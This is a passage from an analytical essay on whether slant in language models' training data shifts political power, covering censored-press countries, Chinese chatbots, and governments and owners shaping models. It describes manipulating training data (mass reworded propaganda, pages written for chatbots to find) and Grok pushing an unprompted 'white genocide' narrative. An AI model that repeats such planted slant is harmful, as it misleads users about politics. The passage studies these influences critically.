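In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data: Why Talk About Bias When We Mean Power?*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2022) question the word "bias" because they think it reduces social problems to faults in a dataset that engineers can fix. It also draws attention to the worker who chose a label and away from the company that wrote the instructions, set the pay and decided which labels existed. "Studying up", a phrase from the anthropologist Laura Nader, means studying the people in charge. Miceli and colleagues want researchers to examine the history, working conditions and viewpoints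 behind a dataset, and want these recorded in its documentation.

By this argument, even a perfectly balanced corpus could serve the powerful, because a company would still decide what counts as balanced. That seems right, and it explains why better data alone might not change who holds power. But a company's control of a dataset doesn't prove that the resulting model gives it, or anyone else, *more* power. Proving that still requires the kind of evidence that the facial-recognition study found.

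### Why the effect may be small

A user who distrusts one model can ask another. This helps more with refusals than with slanted answers, because users may not notice the slant. Competing models may also share a slant, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did when Waight and colleagues asked them about China in Chinese.

Users do seem to notice more heavy-handed attempts to persuade them. In the basic-income experiment, those with the covertly persuasive chatbot were somewhat more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it, but they didn't use it significantly less during the study.

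Training data are also only one influence on what people believe. Pan says in Truex's interview that she worries less about persuasion than many others do, because people hear from many sources and have limited attention. She and Roberts are more concerned that information is becoming centralised again. Roberts compares the few leading AI companies to the few television channels before cable, which critics thought had too much influence and were easy to co-opt. If most people get their answers from three or four models, they will have fewer other sources to offset a slant.

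Censorship can also damage the censor's own tools. Eddie Yang, who also co-wrote the *Nature* study on state media, argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that people under repression hide what they think, which leaves the government little useful data for training AI. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), describes an experiment with Chinese data in which AI became less accurate at censorship as existing censorship increased. Accuracy fell most in a crisis, when people start to say what they think. Text from free countries made the AI better at censoring, so an open web can also help a censor.

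The most serious objection is that nobody has measured a change in power caused by a language model's slant. Researchers have measured opinions, signatures, simulated hiring decisions and refusals. To measure power, they could compare votes, protests or officials' conduct in similar regions before and after an assistant became available in the local language. They would still have to separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having an assistant at all.

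### More honest than the newspaper

That distinction matters most in countries where the press is censored. Suppose a student in such a country asks a foreign assistant about a protest over land. In the local newspapers, 95 per cent of statements about the government's role are favourable, compared with 70 per cent in the assistant's answer in the national language and 40 per cent in its English answer. The 37-country audit suggests that gaps between answers in the two languages are common where the press isn't free.

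The student's answer is biased compared with the English answer, but she was never going to read the English answer, so this comparison can't show whether the assistant helps the government. If she would otherwise have read the newspaper, the assistant has given her a more critical account and slightly weakens the government's control.

Other users might otherwise have found an uncensored source, such as a site run by exiles, where 40 per cent of statements are favourable to the government. The assistant's answer is more favourable than what they would have read there. On these figures, the assistant makes the average account people read more favourable only if more than 45 per cent of them would otherwise have used the uncensored source. But the average counts every user equally, and the people who seek out exiles' sites may include those most likely to organise a protest. A government might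 gain from misleading them even if everyone else became better informed.

The comparison also depends on how much the student trusts each source. She may know the newspaper is propaganda and discount its 95 per cent to 60. If she takes the assistant's 70 per cent at face value, the assistant leaves her with a better opinion of the government than the newspaper would, even though the assistant is less slanted.

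So whether an assistant entrenches or erodes control depends on how its effect compares with what people would have believed and done without it. The effect of the training data has a different baseline, which is how the same assistant would have answered had the state published nothing. If that answer would have been 50 per cent favourable, the state's text has raised the figure by 20 points, to 70 per cent. The assistant can still weaken the government's control, but the government's text limits how much.

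The same answer can have the opposite effect elsewhere. One of the student's relatives, who lives in Canada and asks in the same language, has access to a free press, so the assistant's answer may replace more critical reporting she would otherwise have read.

The student also needs access to a foreign assistant. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) reports that repressive governments have stepped up efforts to cut people off from the global internet. China blocks ChatGPT, and Roberts says most people there will use DeepSeek instead. Chinese chatbots aren't necessarily less censored than the press. The China Media Project describes a local protest during which the microblogging site Weibo blocked searches about the incident, and says the authorities were bringing chatbots into the same censorship system. Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek and other Chinese chatbots for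 *Controlling information in the age of AI* and concluded that they offer no prospect of reliable information for now. Such a chatbot gives the government another outlet without benefiting citizens.

### Publishing for the machines

Most of the official text in today's corpora was written for human readers. Waight and colleagues expect that to change, because governments now have a reason to publish text for models to learn from. Governments that control the press are well placed to do this, since their outlets tend to stay open to crawlers and can all repeat the same message.

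Roberts thinks this gives new value to propaganda that few people read. Posts by paid commentators on Chinese social media may matter less to human readers in future, but they can still end up in the next model's training data. AI also makes such text very cheap to produce. A ministry could have a model write thousands of reworded versions of one article, which developers would find harder to remove than exact copies.

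Government publishing has the most influence on a model in languages with little text online. If a language has 100,000 pages online, a ministry that adds 10,000 will supply 9 per cent of the total. In a language with a billion pages, the same 10,000 would be about one page in 100,000. AI companies may also have few staff who can read the smaller language.

The owners of AI companies have similar incentives and can act on them more directly. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, and xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's software had caused it. An owner who changed the training text instead could influence answers without making the chatbot raise the subject unprompted.

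An owner's text can also reach other companies' models. As Shu and colleagues note, xAI has used AI to produce its own encyclopaedia, Grokipedia. If rival developers collect it from the web as they collect Wikipedia, its slant could enter their models. Political campaigns and businesses have also started trying to influence chatbots by writing web pages for them to find. Velez and colleagues think biased sources of this kind could have a larger effect than the hidden instructions they tested.
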